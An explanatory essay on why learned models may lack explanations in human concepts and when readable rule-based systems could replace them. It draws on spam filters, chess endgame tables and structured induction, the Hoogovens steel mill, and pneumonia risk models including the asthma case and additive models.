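# Why a learned model may have no explanation in human concepts, and when a rule-based system could replace it

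## A spam filter and the two arguments about explanation

Interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people how a program arrives at its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes a learned program line by line. An engineer chooses the program's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. When the finished program refuses a loan or hides an email, the people affected usually want the reason in terms they already understand.

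Two arguments suggest that this request is harder to meet than it looks. One is that the program's computation need not correspond to any concepts people have, so an accurate account of it may explain nothing to them. The other is that an explanation good enough to satisfy people would also work as an ordinary set of rules, so nobody would need the original program. Spam filtering is a small enough task to illustrate both.

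### One message, two filters

Suppose a programmer writes a filter by hand and starts with three rules:

1. If the subject line contains "!!!", add 2 points.
2. If the body contains the word "click", add 2 points.
3. If the sender is in the recipient's address book, subtract 5 points.

Any message with 3 points or more goes to the spam folder. Suppose a stranger sends a message with the subject "Final notice!!!" and the body "Your account renews tonight at 40 dollars per month", in bright red letters. Only the rule about exclamation marks applies, so the message gets 2 points and reaches the inbox.

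Real filters work this way. SpamAssassin, a free filter, adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message and by default marks it as spam if the total reaches 5.0 points, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. One of the filter's rules tests for exactly those three exclamation marks.

The alternative is to let a program find the signs of spam. It takes a few thousand messages that the recipient has already sorted and fits one number, a weight, to each word or scrap of code that occurs in them. A positive weight counts towards spam and a negative one against it. To judge a new message, the filter adds the weights of the items it contains to a fixed starting value and turns the sum *s* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). With invented weights, the red message comes out like this:

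| Item | Weight | In the message? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting value | −1.0 | always counted | −1.0 |
| "ff0000" (web code for bright red) | +2.4 | yes | +2.4 |
| "click" | +1.6 | no | 0 |
| "per" | +0.9 | yes | +0.9 |
| "account" | +0.5 | yes | +0.5 |
| "tonight" | −1.3 | yes | −1.3 |
| "meeting" | −2.0 | no | 0 |
| **sum** | | | **+1.5** |

A sum of 1.5 gives a spam probability of 0.82, so the message goes to the spam folder. If the letters were black, the sum would be −0.9 and the probability 0.29, so the filter would let the message through.

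The weights in the table are made up, but the odd items are real. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months writing rules by hand. They worked well at first. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the innocent mail. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more real mail. He then built a filter from word counts in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no innocent mail. It gave high spam probabilities to words he would have guessed, but also to "per", "FL" and "ff0000", the code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

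Graham's filter gave each word the probability that a message containing it was spam, picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5, and combined those probabilities by Bayes' rule. This is equivalent to adding weights, as in the table, if each word with probability *q* has the weight log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). In one of his examples, "madam" has a probability of 0.99, or a weight of about +4.6, and "shortest" has a probability of 0.047, or a weight of about −3.0.

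### What counts as an explanation

The word-weighing filter is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than written by a person. The three handwritten rules are a rule-based system, a program that decides by explicit conditions that a person can read. A system still counts as rule-based if an algorithm found its conditions.

Rule-based systems and learned models overlap. People wrote SpamAssassin's conditions, but a small neural network sets the points for each one, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* The filter in the table is a learned model, but anyone can read it because it has only seven numbers. A programmer could copy them into seven lines of if-then code and have a rule-based system with identical outputs. Researchers use the term "interpretable model" for a model whose form they have restricted so that people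 can read it directly, such as a short list of rules or a short sum.

Copying a model into a page of conditions by reading off its numbers stops being practical as models grow. By December 2024 Gmail was filtering with a large language model, a kind of program that typically contains billions of fitted numbers, too many to copy this way. Google trained it on phishing, malware and spam, and Wen (2024) reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that it blocked 20% more spam than before.

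Explanations of a model can fail in two separate ways. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation to make sense to a human user and to accurately reflect the model. An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model computes, and intelligible if a person can follow it and use it to predict or judge the model's outputs.

The filter has no weight for pressure and would have let the red message through if it had been in black, so "The filter blocked it because it pressed the reader for money" is intelligible but false. The sum in the table is faithful, and it is also intelligible because it has only seven weights. A complete sum with a hundred thousand weights would still be faithful, but few people could use it to predict anything.

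Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a finished model. A simple method deletes one item at a time and reports which deletion changes the score most. For the red message, it would correctly report "ff0000". But this explains only one message. A red message whose only other listed word is "meeting" scores −0.6 and reaches the inbox, so "red means spam" is not the filter's rule. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the model's whole behaviour global, and the difference matters for the claim that an explanation could replace a model.

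A human concept is a category that people already use and can recognise in new instances, such as a sales pitch or a threat. A machine concept is a regularity that a model uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The association between "per" and spam that the filter uses is a small example of a machine concept.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three reasons why someone might be unable to understand a filter's decision. People had been using the word "opacity" for all three without distinguishing them.

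One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide its method from competitors, or from spammers who would write messages to evade the filter. Another source is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. Disclosure or an outside audit would help with secrecy, and education would help with illiteracy.

Even a trained engineer with full access to a model faces the kind of opacity that Burrell traced to machine learning itself. Training searches a very large number of dimensions at once for the settings that give the fewest errors. A spam filter has one dimension for every word in its vocabulary, and an image classifier has one for every pixel. People reason with a few meaningful considerations at a time, and nothing in the search favours settings that can be interpreted this way. The code may be clear and each training example easy to understand, but the numbers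 they produce together may have no meaning that a reader can find.

The first of Burrell's two examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It passes an image's pixels through a layer of "hidden units", each of which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and then outputs a guess at the digit. Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a small picture. The pictures do not show bars or curves, though a person would explain how an 8 differs from a 1 by describing closed loops and an upright bar. The network recognises digits well without dividing the job into the parts that a person would name.

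Burrell's other example is a familiar scam email in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. People recognise the scam by its plot. The learned filter she examined treated the message as an unordered collection of words and added up their weights, so it could not use the plot. An accurate explanation of its decision is a list of words, many of them ordinary, and it leaves out what makes the message a scam to a human reader.

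Graham's spam filter gave "republic" a high spam probability because the word is common in Nigerian scam emails, and this helped it catch an unrelated piece of spam. He first called this an accident, then partly took that back because dubious business offers often involve poorer countries, which are more likely to have "republic" in their names.

The email example shows that a filter can work without the concept a person would use, at least when the filter ignores word order by design. The digit network is better evidence, because nothing in its design prevented it from learning bars and loops. But looking at hidden units one at a time is a weak way to search for human concepts, because a concept could be spread across several units and not be visible in the picture of any single one.

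### Too complex to grasp, or readable and strange

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas adapted Burrell's scheme in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They argue that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems that have little to do with machine learning in particular. Learned models differ from other systems in two properties, which critics often confuse.

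A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". The test is whether a person can correctly work out the model's outputs from its inputs in their head. This is easier when there are few inputs and when, as an input increases, the output changes at a steady rate, always moves in the same direction, and does not jump. The filter in the table meets all four conditions reasonably well, while a large neural network usually does badly on most of them.

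Selbst and Barocas call a model "nonintuitive" when people can read its rules but cannot tell a sensible story about why those rules should hold. One of their examples is a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can follow a rule based on that finding, but the rule doesn't show whether the finding reflects something real about those employees or is a coincidence. Selbst and Barocas chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because they mean cases where intuition gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

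All of SpamAssassin's rules and scores are open to view. Some rules add points based on a built-in word-counting filter's estimate of how likely a message is to be spam. Users have noticed that the rule for about 80% can carry more points than the rule for 99%, which looks like a mistake. According to Apache SpamAssassin, a message rated 99% will usually match many other rules as well, so the fitting procedure can lower the points for the 99% rule to protect innocent mail, and the message's total will still be high enough. Someone who read only the scores, without knowing how the fitting works, could not have found this reason.

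A usable description of its rules is enough to fix an inscrutable model, but if the model is nonintuitive, people need to know why it has those rules. Selbst and Barocas argue that this explanation has to come from the process that produced the model. They are also wary of judging anything by whether there is a sensible story for it. They discuss a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and admit that while writing they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, though either version would have sounded convincing.

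Burrell's digit network does not fit neatly under either heading. It is hard to understand mainly because the parts of its computation have no ready meaning, and less because of the number of rules. Selbst and Barocas count this as a form of inscrutability but mostly set it aside, because the credit models that interest them use inputs chosen by experts, such as length of employment. An account of neural networks has to address it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes such systems as opaque both because they perform too many operations for anyone to survey and because any single operation is hard to interpret.

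### The arguments, premise by premise

The mismatch argument is the claim that a model's computation need not correspond to human concepts, so that an accurate account of it may explain nothing. Written out, it runs:

- M1. Training selects numbers that fit the data, and does not require them to correspond to human concepts.
- M2. The machine concepts that a successful model uses therefore often have no human counterpart.
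- M3. A faithful explanation has to describe the machine concepts that the model uses.
- M4. An explanation is intelligible only if it consists of human concepts and is short enough for a person to use.
- M5. So a faithful explanation of a successful model is often not intelligible.

M1 is hard to dispute for models trained in the ordinary way, but the "therefore" in M2 needs more support. A search that does not require human concepts may still arrive at them, because they are useful for the task or because people produced the data. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take something close to M2 as a starting premise. They expect careful inspection to find differences even where a machine concept and a human one seem to match, as with the sentiment of a text. They also consider the view that the gap will close as models improve, and reply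 that models that surpass people are likely to widen it.

M4 also has a weakness, because people can learn new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts, much as chess players coined "fork" and "pin". They concede that any concept may be describable in existing words, but object that the description would be too long. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and would struggle to explain a "houseboat". If they are right, M4 is mainly a premise about how long an explanation can be before people can no longer use it.

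The redundancy argument is the claim that a faithful and intelligible explanation would make the learned model unnecessary, because its rules could be run instead:

- R1. A faithful and intelligible explanation of a model states conditions that settle the model's output for every input.
- R2. A programmer can write conditions that a person can follow as a rule-based system.
- R3. That system would perform as well as the model.
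- R4. Where a rule-based system performs as well as a learned model, nobody needs the learned model.
- R5. So nobody needs a learned model that has a faithful and intelligible explanation.

Cynthia Rudin makes a version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she observes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model. Robbins's version, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), starts from the claim that anyone who already knows which reasons are acceptable could use standard automation.

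Most explanations in use would fail to satisfy R1. For example, "It was the red text" is true of one message but can't be used to classify the next one. R3 follows easily if the explanation is complete. For the approximate explanations that people have in practice, whether R3 holds has to be measured. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this by turning explanations into predictors and comparing their accuracy with the original model's. A set of rules could also replace the model without accurately describing how it works, if the rules reached the same outputs in a different way.

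R4 does not distinguish between using a model to sort mail and using one to find out how to sort it. Once a programmer has the table of weights, she can run it as rules. But she would not have thought of "ff0000" without fitting the model, and Graham had not thought of it after six months of looking at spam. The weights also go out of date. When spammers change the spelling of a word to get past a filter, a filter that keeps refitting to new mail picks up the new spelling, but last month's rules do not. So a learned model might be unnecessary for sorting current mail but still necessary for finding new rules as spam changes.

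Together the arguments form a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep a learned model and also have it explained. If the model has no explanation that is both faithful and intelligible, the request for one must fail. If it has one, then by the redundancy argument the explanation could replace the model. The mismatch argument gives a reason to expect that the most capable models will be the ones without such an explanation, though the dilemma does not depend on it. Anyone who wants to avoid the dilemma has to reject one of the premises or accept partial explanations that are still worth having, such as one that exposes a single bad reason.

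Four of the premises can be tested. M2 is a factual claim about particular models, and there is evidence on it from medical image classifiers, chess engines and large language models. M4 concerns people as well as machines. Chess endgame tables are correct and complete, so they show whether that is enough for understanding. Chess engines show whether experts can learn a concept they lacked, and mathematical results on the length of explanations bear on how short a faithful one can be. For R3, researchers have compared readable models with opaque ones at predicting pneumonia deaths and re-arrests. R4 can be tested in lending, where the question is whether a lender can know the acceptable reasons in advance. It can also be tested with a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), whose procedure researchers worked out only after training had produced it.

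## Chess endgame tables: complete and correct, but not explanatory

An endgame table is a computer file that lists every possible position with a given small set of chess pieces, such as a king and queen against a king and rook. For each position, it gives the result with best play by both sides, and often the number of moves to reach it. A program calculates the table from the rules of chess, not from examples, so the table is not a learned model.

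An endgame table is still a good test of one part of the mismatch argument. When people cannot understand a neural network, the cause may be secrecy, errors, or numbers that nobody can interpret. A table has none of these problems, because anyone can read its entries, and each entry is correct and has a plain meaning. If strong players still cannot learn from it how to play, then an account can be complete, correct and open without explaining anything.

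### Working backwards from checkmate

The calculation starts with finished games and goes back one half-move at a time, a half-move being a single turn by one player. Suppose White has a king and queen and Black has only a king. The program first finds every position in which Black has the move and is in checkmate, and labels it 0. It then labels earlier positions, with a different test for each side:

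- With White to move, a position gets a label if at least one White move leads to a labelled position. The new label is one more than the lowest that White can reach.
- With Black to move, a position gets a label only if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a labelled position. The new label is one more than the highest of these, because Black will hold out for as long as possible.

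Each square's name is a letter from a to h for its column and a number from 1 to 8 for its row. In one position, White has a king on g6 and a queen on a7, Black has a king on g8, and it is Black's move. The black king can move only to f8 or h8. If it moves to f8, the queen mates on f7, and if it moves to h8, the queen mates on g7. The positions after Black's two possible moves both have the label 1, so the original position gets 2. If White's king is on h5 instead and it is White's move, White cannot mate immediately but can move the king to g6, so this position gets 3. The program stops when a full pass adds no new labels. White cannot force a win from any position that is still blank.

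Niblett (1982) wrote this down as a sequence of sets in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*. Let *S*(*v*) be the positions that one legal move can reach from *v*, and let *I*₀ be the finished positions. For odd *n*, *I*ₙ holds the new positions *v* for which *S*(*v*) has a member in *I*ₙ₋₁. For even *n*, it holds the new positions *v* for which *S*(*v*) has a member in *I*ₙ₋₁ and lies wholly inside *I*₁ ∪ *I*₃ ∪ … ∪ *I*ₙ₋₁. White plays perfectly from the completed table by always moving to the lowest-numbered set available, and Black by always moving to the highest, counting a blank position as infinity.

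Working backwards takes little computation because the program determines each position's result only once. For king and pawn against king, the longest win takes 38 half-moves. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) estimated that working backwards takes about 7.6 million look-ups. A forward search with about eight moves to try at each turn would have to visit 8³⁸ positions, or roughly 10³⁴, for each of about 200,000 starting positions.

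Programmers sometimes make mistakes when building these tables. One of Shapiro's tables counted a position as a win for White because he had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, but in that position both promotions give stalemate. The usual check is for several people to build the same table separately. Niblett reports that three independent tables for rook against knight agreed, one of them position by position with his own. A table that has passed such a check is almost certainly correct.

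Each entry amounts to a rule of the form "if the pieces stand on these squares and White has the move, White wins in N half-moves." So a table is also a rule-based system with a very large number of rules, and it perfectly describes what a program playing from it will do.

### The Toronto demonstration

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories took a table for queen against rook to a computing congress in Toronto. The table had about 4 million entries, even after he left out symmetrical positions. The artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie wrote an account of what happened, which van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

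The side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can usually force the win against any human defender. Two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against Thompson's program, which defended with the rook by playing from the table. The masters tried many times and could not win.

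They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence but could get none from Thompson or his program. Michie wrote that the program had "no conceptual interface". In his view, the table contained no ideas, themes or goals that a player could use, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

Niblett, who dates the event to 1978, later identified one of the ideas. He wrote that part of the masters' trouble was that the optimal defence moved the rook away from its king. Chess theory advises against this because a rook on its own is easier to win with a double attack. He and his colleagues in Edinburgh saw something similar with rook against knight. Niblett thought that masters plan to avoid lines too complicated to analyse, and that their theory had developed around this limit. He expected them to solve such endings once they knew more.

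So at least one feature of the defence can be described briefly and correctly in words every player knows. This is some evidence against treating what happened in Toronto as proof that the table was beyond human concepts. But "the rook may leave its king" is only a partial explanation. Nobody could play the ending from it, because it leaves out which square the defender should choose and how the attacker can win.

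### Michie's human window

Michie generalised from this to a test for programs, which he called the human window (Michie 1982, *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II*). The idea is that many programs can play the same ending equally well but divide the work differently between calculation and memory.

One extreme is a program that contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. It calculates every line of play to the end of the game. A person can easily check that the program is correct but can't carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few moves and replies. Michie called it intelligible but not executable by a person.

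The table is the opposite extreme. Someone could print it like a telephone directory, and then anybody could look up a position and play the right move. But the bare move gives no hint of why it helps, and to a master it may even look wrong. The table is executable but not intelligible in Michie's sense. The window is the range in between where a person can do both. Van Emden and Vellino fill it in for queen against rook with two kinds of program:

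| How the program chooses a move | Can a person see why it works? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches every line to the end | yes | no |
| Recognises the kind of position, picks a subgoal, searches a few moves for it | yes | yes |
| Recognises the kind of position and plays the move that goes with it | yes | yes |
| Looks up the exact position | no | yes |

The demand for short explanations in human concepts combines two requirements. A person must be able to follow the explanation and use it to predict the program's moves. An explanation can meet one requirement without the other. The search program is only a few lines long, and a chess player would find everything in it familiar, but knowing it would not have helped Berliner and Day.

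The table above is a little too favourable to the two programs in the middle. A program that groups positions into kinds is inside the window only if people can recognise the kinds, and van Emden and Vellino assume that they can. Michie's colleagues spent the following decade investigating whether anyone could find such kinds for a hard ending.

### The Hoogovens steel mill

Michie was interested in chess endings only as a way to study a problem he saw in industry. His example was a rolling mill at the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, where a hot slab of steel passes through a series of rollers. Each roller makes the slab thinner, so each has to turn faster than the one before. A wrong speed can stop the whole line, which is extremely expensive.

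The company had accurate mathematical models of the process and put a computer in control. When the results disappointed, it brought the operators back as supervisors who could override the computer. According to Van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under automatic control, so they were tempted to step in when it was running well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they needed to.

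Shapiro reports that the mill's productivity dropped abruptly in 1975, and investigators spent 18 months on the causes. They found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory in the programs and took to "standing well back" until things were very clearly going wrong. Output fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The existing displays showed only the state of the process, and the investigators recommended ones that would help operators predict what the system would do and understand its decisions.

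This is a single case, and both accounts rest on the same 1977 magazine report. It also differs from the endgame table, because the engineers who wrote the control programs could presumably follow them. Some of the operators' trouble was what Burrell called technical illiteracy. But the case shows why the second half of Michie's test matters. The operators needed to predict the controller's next action quickly enough to judge whether to interfere, and a correct copy of its equations would not have let them do that.

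### Asking the experts

The most direct way to translate a table into human concepts is to have an expert study it. Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight had disproved the textbook view that the knight's side could hold out in a well-known defensive formation. A. J. Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, studied the ending at length using the table, and researchers then tested him. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call him the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that he could not master the whole ending but had reached "at least partial mastery".

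Roycroft divided a sample solution into five phases and described each one, and *EG* published descriptions of how to win for other players to read. So a very good player can learn new things by studying a table for a long time, though in this case Roycroft did not learn everything.

Michie and Hayes-Michie chose an ending they thought was harder still, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest wins in the table, 71 moves of perfect play by both sides, and asked them to divide it into phases or describe any features they noticed. Three replied, and all three asked that nobody make public use of their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie put this down to awe at the complexity of the problem. The three requests are stronger evidence for that than the ten missing replies, since those grandmasters may just have been too busy for an unpaid questionnaire.

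### Trees that were right and unreadable

The alternative was to have a program find the rules. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 builds decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. ID3 builds a tree that fits a small random sample, looks for cases outside the sample that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample, and builds a new tree. If it has a complete table to check against, it can repeat this until no exceptions remain.

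Shapiro applied this to an ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against a king and rook. It is White's turn, and the tree has to decide whether White can win. With chess experts, he worked out 36 questions about a position, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. The 209,718 legal positions produce only 3,196 different combinations of answers.

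Shapiro varied the program's settings to produce 50 trees from these questions, and every tree classified all 209,718 positions correctly. The trees were tiny compared with the table, averaging about 96 nodes, but he judged them poor because he wanted "brain-compatible" rules, which a person could understand and check mentally on any example.

A chess expert could have explained each of the 36 questions. The trees were still hard to follow because the program had chosen the examples and arranged the questions on statistical grounds, without regard for what a player would group together. An explanation can therefore be complete and correct, use only human concepts, and have fewer than a hundred nodes, yet still be unintelligible.

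### Structured induction

Shapiro's remedy, developed with Niblett, was to have an expert divide the problem before the program saw any examples. The expert names the questions that matter most. If a programmer can't code one of them directly, the expert breaks it into smaller questions, and repeats this until a programmer can code all the lowest-level questions. ID3 then works from the bottom up, building a separate small tree for each part from examples that the expert supplies. The expert checks each tree and corrects it with more examples. The corrected tree is then used as a single question in the tree above.

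For the pawn ending this gave nine small trees. One of them decides whether Black can get to the square where the pawn would become a queen, making use of the delay while White's king is in check. It asks up to five questions:

1. Is Black's king in the way of its own rook? If so, the answer is no.
2. Can the rook achieve a skewer (an attack through one piece on another behind it), or can Black's king attack the pawn? If so, yes.
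3. Is Black's king on the a-file in a position to help the rook? If so, yes.
4. Is it on the eighth rank in a position to help? If so, yes.
5. Is White's king overloaded, with more of the rook's routes to cover than it can manage? If so, yes. Otherwise, no.

In Shapiro's example of the last case, White's king can go to b6 to keep the rook off a5, but then it can't stop the rook from reaching c8 and eventually capturing the pawn. The fifth question settles 28,836 of the 30,714 positions that reach this small tree. A player can go through the list at the board, and ID3 produced it from only six examples.

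The main expert was Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion. After four weeks of work the rules misclassified 1,918 of the 209,718 positions, and after six more weeks they misclassified 15. Up to then the team had worked without a table for this ending. Although the table was unreadable, it was useful for checking even these nearly perfect, readable rules. Once Shapiro had it, he found and corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours, and the comparison also exposed the stalemate mistake in the table.

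The finished rules needed only 61 examples, but they depended on the expert's division of the problem into parts. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without that division, the resulting trees were right on 72% of positions on average, compared with 62% for always answering "White wins".

Using a table to supply the examples saved Shapiro effort in the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, but it made the rules harder to read. Whenever a question failed on a position, he could see the failure at once and change the question to fix it. After enough repairs, the questions became "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the harder ending, he had to keep each question close to what Kopec meant by it, because Kopec was the only judge available. This is a small example of how fitting rules to data can make them less like human concepts, even when a person does the fitting.

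Readable rules can also classify a position correctly for a reason no player would give. In one position, White's king stands on a8, the promotion square of its own pawn, and Black's rook gives checkmate from h8. The rules correctly classified the position as not won by testing whether the king was on the promotion square, although ID3 also had a test for checkmate to choose from. Someone who asked why White was not winning would therefore get an accurate account of how the rules decided, but it would cite the king's square instead of the checkmate.

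Later work suggests that an expert's structure is not always necessary. Gaines (1995), in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, rebuilt Shapiro's solution using networks of rules with exceptions, which can be much more compact than trees. His program found a network very similar to the one made in consultation with experts, and he judged both to be small and comprehensible. Gaines still held that people generally find both trees and ordinary rules hard to understand on substantial problems. He had also chosen a problem for which experts had already found useful questions.

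Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted a program to find the questions too. One of their programs, CIGOL, looked for patterns in raw positions and proposed new concepts to the user. In a recorded session, the user entered two illegal positions with the kings diagonally next to each other. CIGOL found that the pairs of row numbers (4 and 5, then 5 and 6) shared a relation, labelled it "p39" and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". This resembles Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to coin words for machine concepts, except that here a word already existed. The researchers had deliberately started with easy cases. They hoped eventually to extract concepts from endings too complex for any expert, where the user would have no word ready and might not recognise the pattern.

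### What readable rules gave up

Making the rules readable added very little computing time. Shapiro's unstructured trees took on average 15.5% less time to run than his structured rules. The larger limitation is that the rules only separate won positions from the rest. They can completely replace the table for that job, as expected from the redundancy argument, but they don't contain the number of moves to the win, so they can't replace it for someone who wants to play the shortest win.

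Niblett distinguishes correct strategies from optimal ones. A correct strategy never gives away a result, so from a won position it always wins eventually. An optimal strategy also wins as fast as possible. A table provides an optimal strategy, but researchers who tried to write rules from players' knowledge aimed only for a correct one. Niblett found that human play in simple endings is almost never optimal and often not even correct. A person who replaces the table with a method they can remember should expect to take more moves to win.

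Even correctness was hard to achieve with handwritten rules. Ivan Bratko, a colleague of Niblett's, wrote a strategy for defending with a knight against a rook, but it contained errors, and Niblett showed that the second version was also wrong. He argued that repairing such rules led to a system that was difficult to modify and "conceptually opaque", although people had written all of it in chess terms. For the much simpler ending of king and pawn against king, he produced a strategy that he could prove correct by arranging the knowledge in levels.

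The longer wins can be a problem in a real game, because the rules Niblett describes let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. His definition of a correct strategy leaves that rule out, so a method that is easy to remember and correct by his definition can still be too slow to win.

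## Pneumonia and re-arrest: readable models that predict as well

Shapiro's chess rules could be perfect because every chess position has a fixed result. Most decisions that people want explained involve outcomes nobody can predict perfectly, such as whether a patient will die or a defendant will be arrested again. For these decisions, a readable model only has to match an imperfect one, and two much-discussed cases suggest that it often can. In both cases, researchers trained a second, readable model on the same kind of data as the opaque one and found that it predicted about as well. This supports the redundancy argument only indirectly, because nobody explained the opaque model and then ran the explanation in its place.

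### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

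The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers compared models by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is the same kind of weighted sum as the learned spam filter.

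The researchers still decided not to try the network on real patients. They had also trained a less accurate program that learns readable rules, and they noticed that one of its rules assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that, in the records, they died less often than other patients.

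Suppose 20 in 100 asthmatics would die at home and 5 in 100 die in intensive care, compared with 11 in 100 of all patients. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the records show only the death rate of 5 in 100. A model fitted to those records correctly predicts that asthmatics are at low risk under current practice. But the hospital wants to use the model to decide whom to admit. If it followed the model's predictions, it would send asthmatics home, where 20 in 100 would die.

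Nobody found the asthma pattern inside the network. The researchers inferred that it must be there if the rule learner had picked it up. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without asthmatics or deleting asthma from its inputs, but they worried about the patterns they didn't know about. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

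The rule "asthma lowers risk" consists entirely of human concepts, so the mismatch argument does not explain this failure. The rule is what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive, meaning that anyone can read it without learning why it holds. The reason came from someone who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. A perfectly faithful explanation of the network would have exposed the pattern but not the reason for it.

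### Additive models

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a kind of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, so every extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

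Here *p* is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve for one input, such as age or temperature. A program builds the curves from many small decision trees. A curve can take almost any shape, but the model only adds up the contributions, so a reader can study one curve at a time.

Sometimes the effect of one input depends on another. Cancer, for instance, raises the risk most in the youngest patients. To allow for this, the program first fits a curve for each input, then looks for pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining error, and adds the best few as terms of the form *f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). A reader can view each pair term as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and keeps 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

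About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline score of −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a score of at least −0.85, or at least a 30% risk of death. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, so a 40-year-old with every other term at zero has a score of about −2.47 and a risk of about 8%.

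Caruana and colleagues tested the method on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The comparison included two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
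| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The neural network is missing from the table because Caruana and colleagues did not rerun it. They report that it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it at roughly 0.86. The readable model therefore probably came close to the network, but there is no sign that it did better.

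Part of the additive model's accuracy came from using raw measurements instead of ranges chosen by doctors. For the original project, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 73 to 75 and 76 to 79. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model with pairs on those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. This small drop fits the mismatch argument, since the shapes the program found in the data predicted better than the experts' ranges. The model was still readable, because a doctor can follow a graph of risk against age without having a word for every bend in it.

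The bends in the curves are harder to explain. The age curve is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may be related to retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. They wonder whether the jump at 86 arises because doctors treat the very old differently, or whether it is an accident of the fitting. The heart-rate curve looked odd because of how the hospitals recorded the data. They entered a rate of 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and they recorded no rates between 40 and 120.

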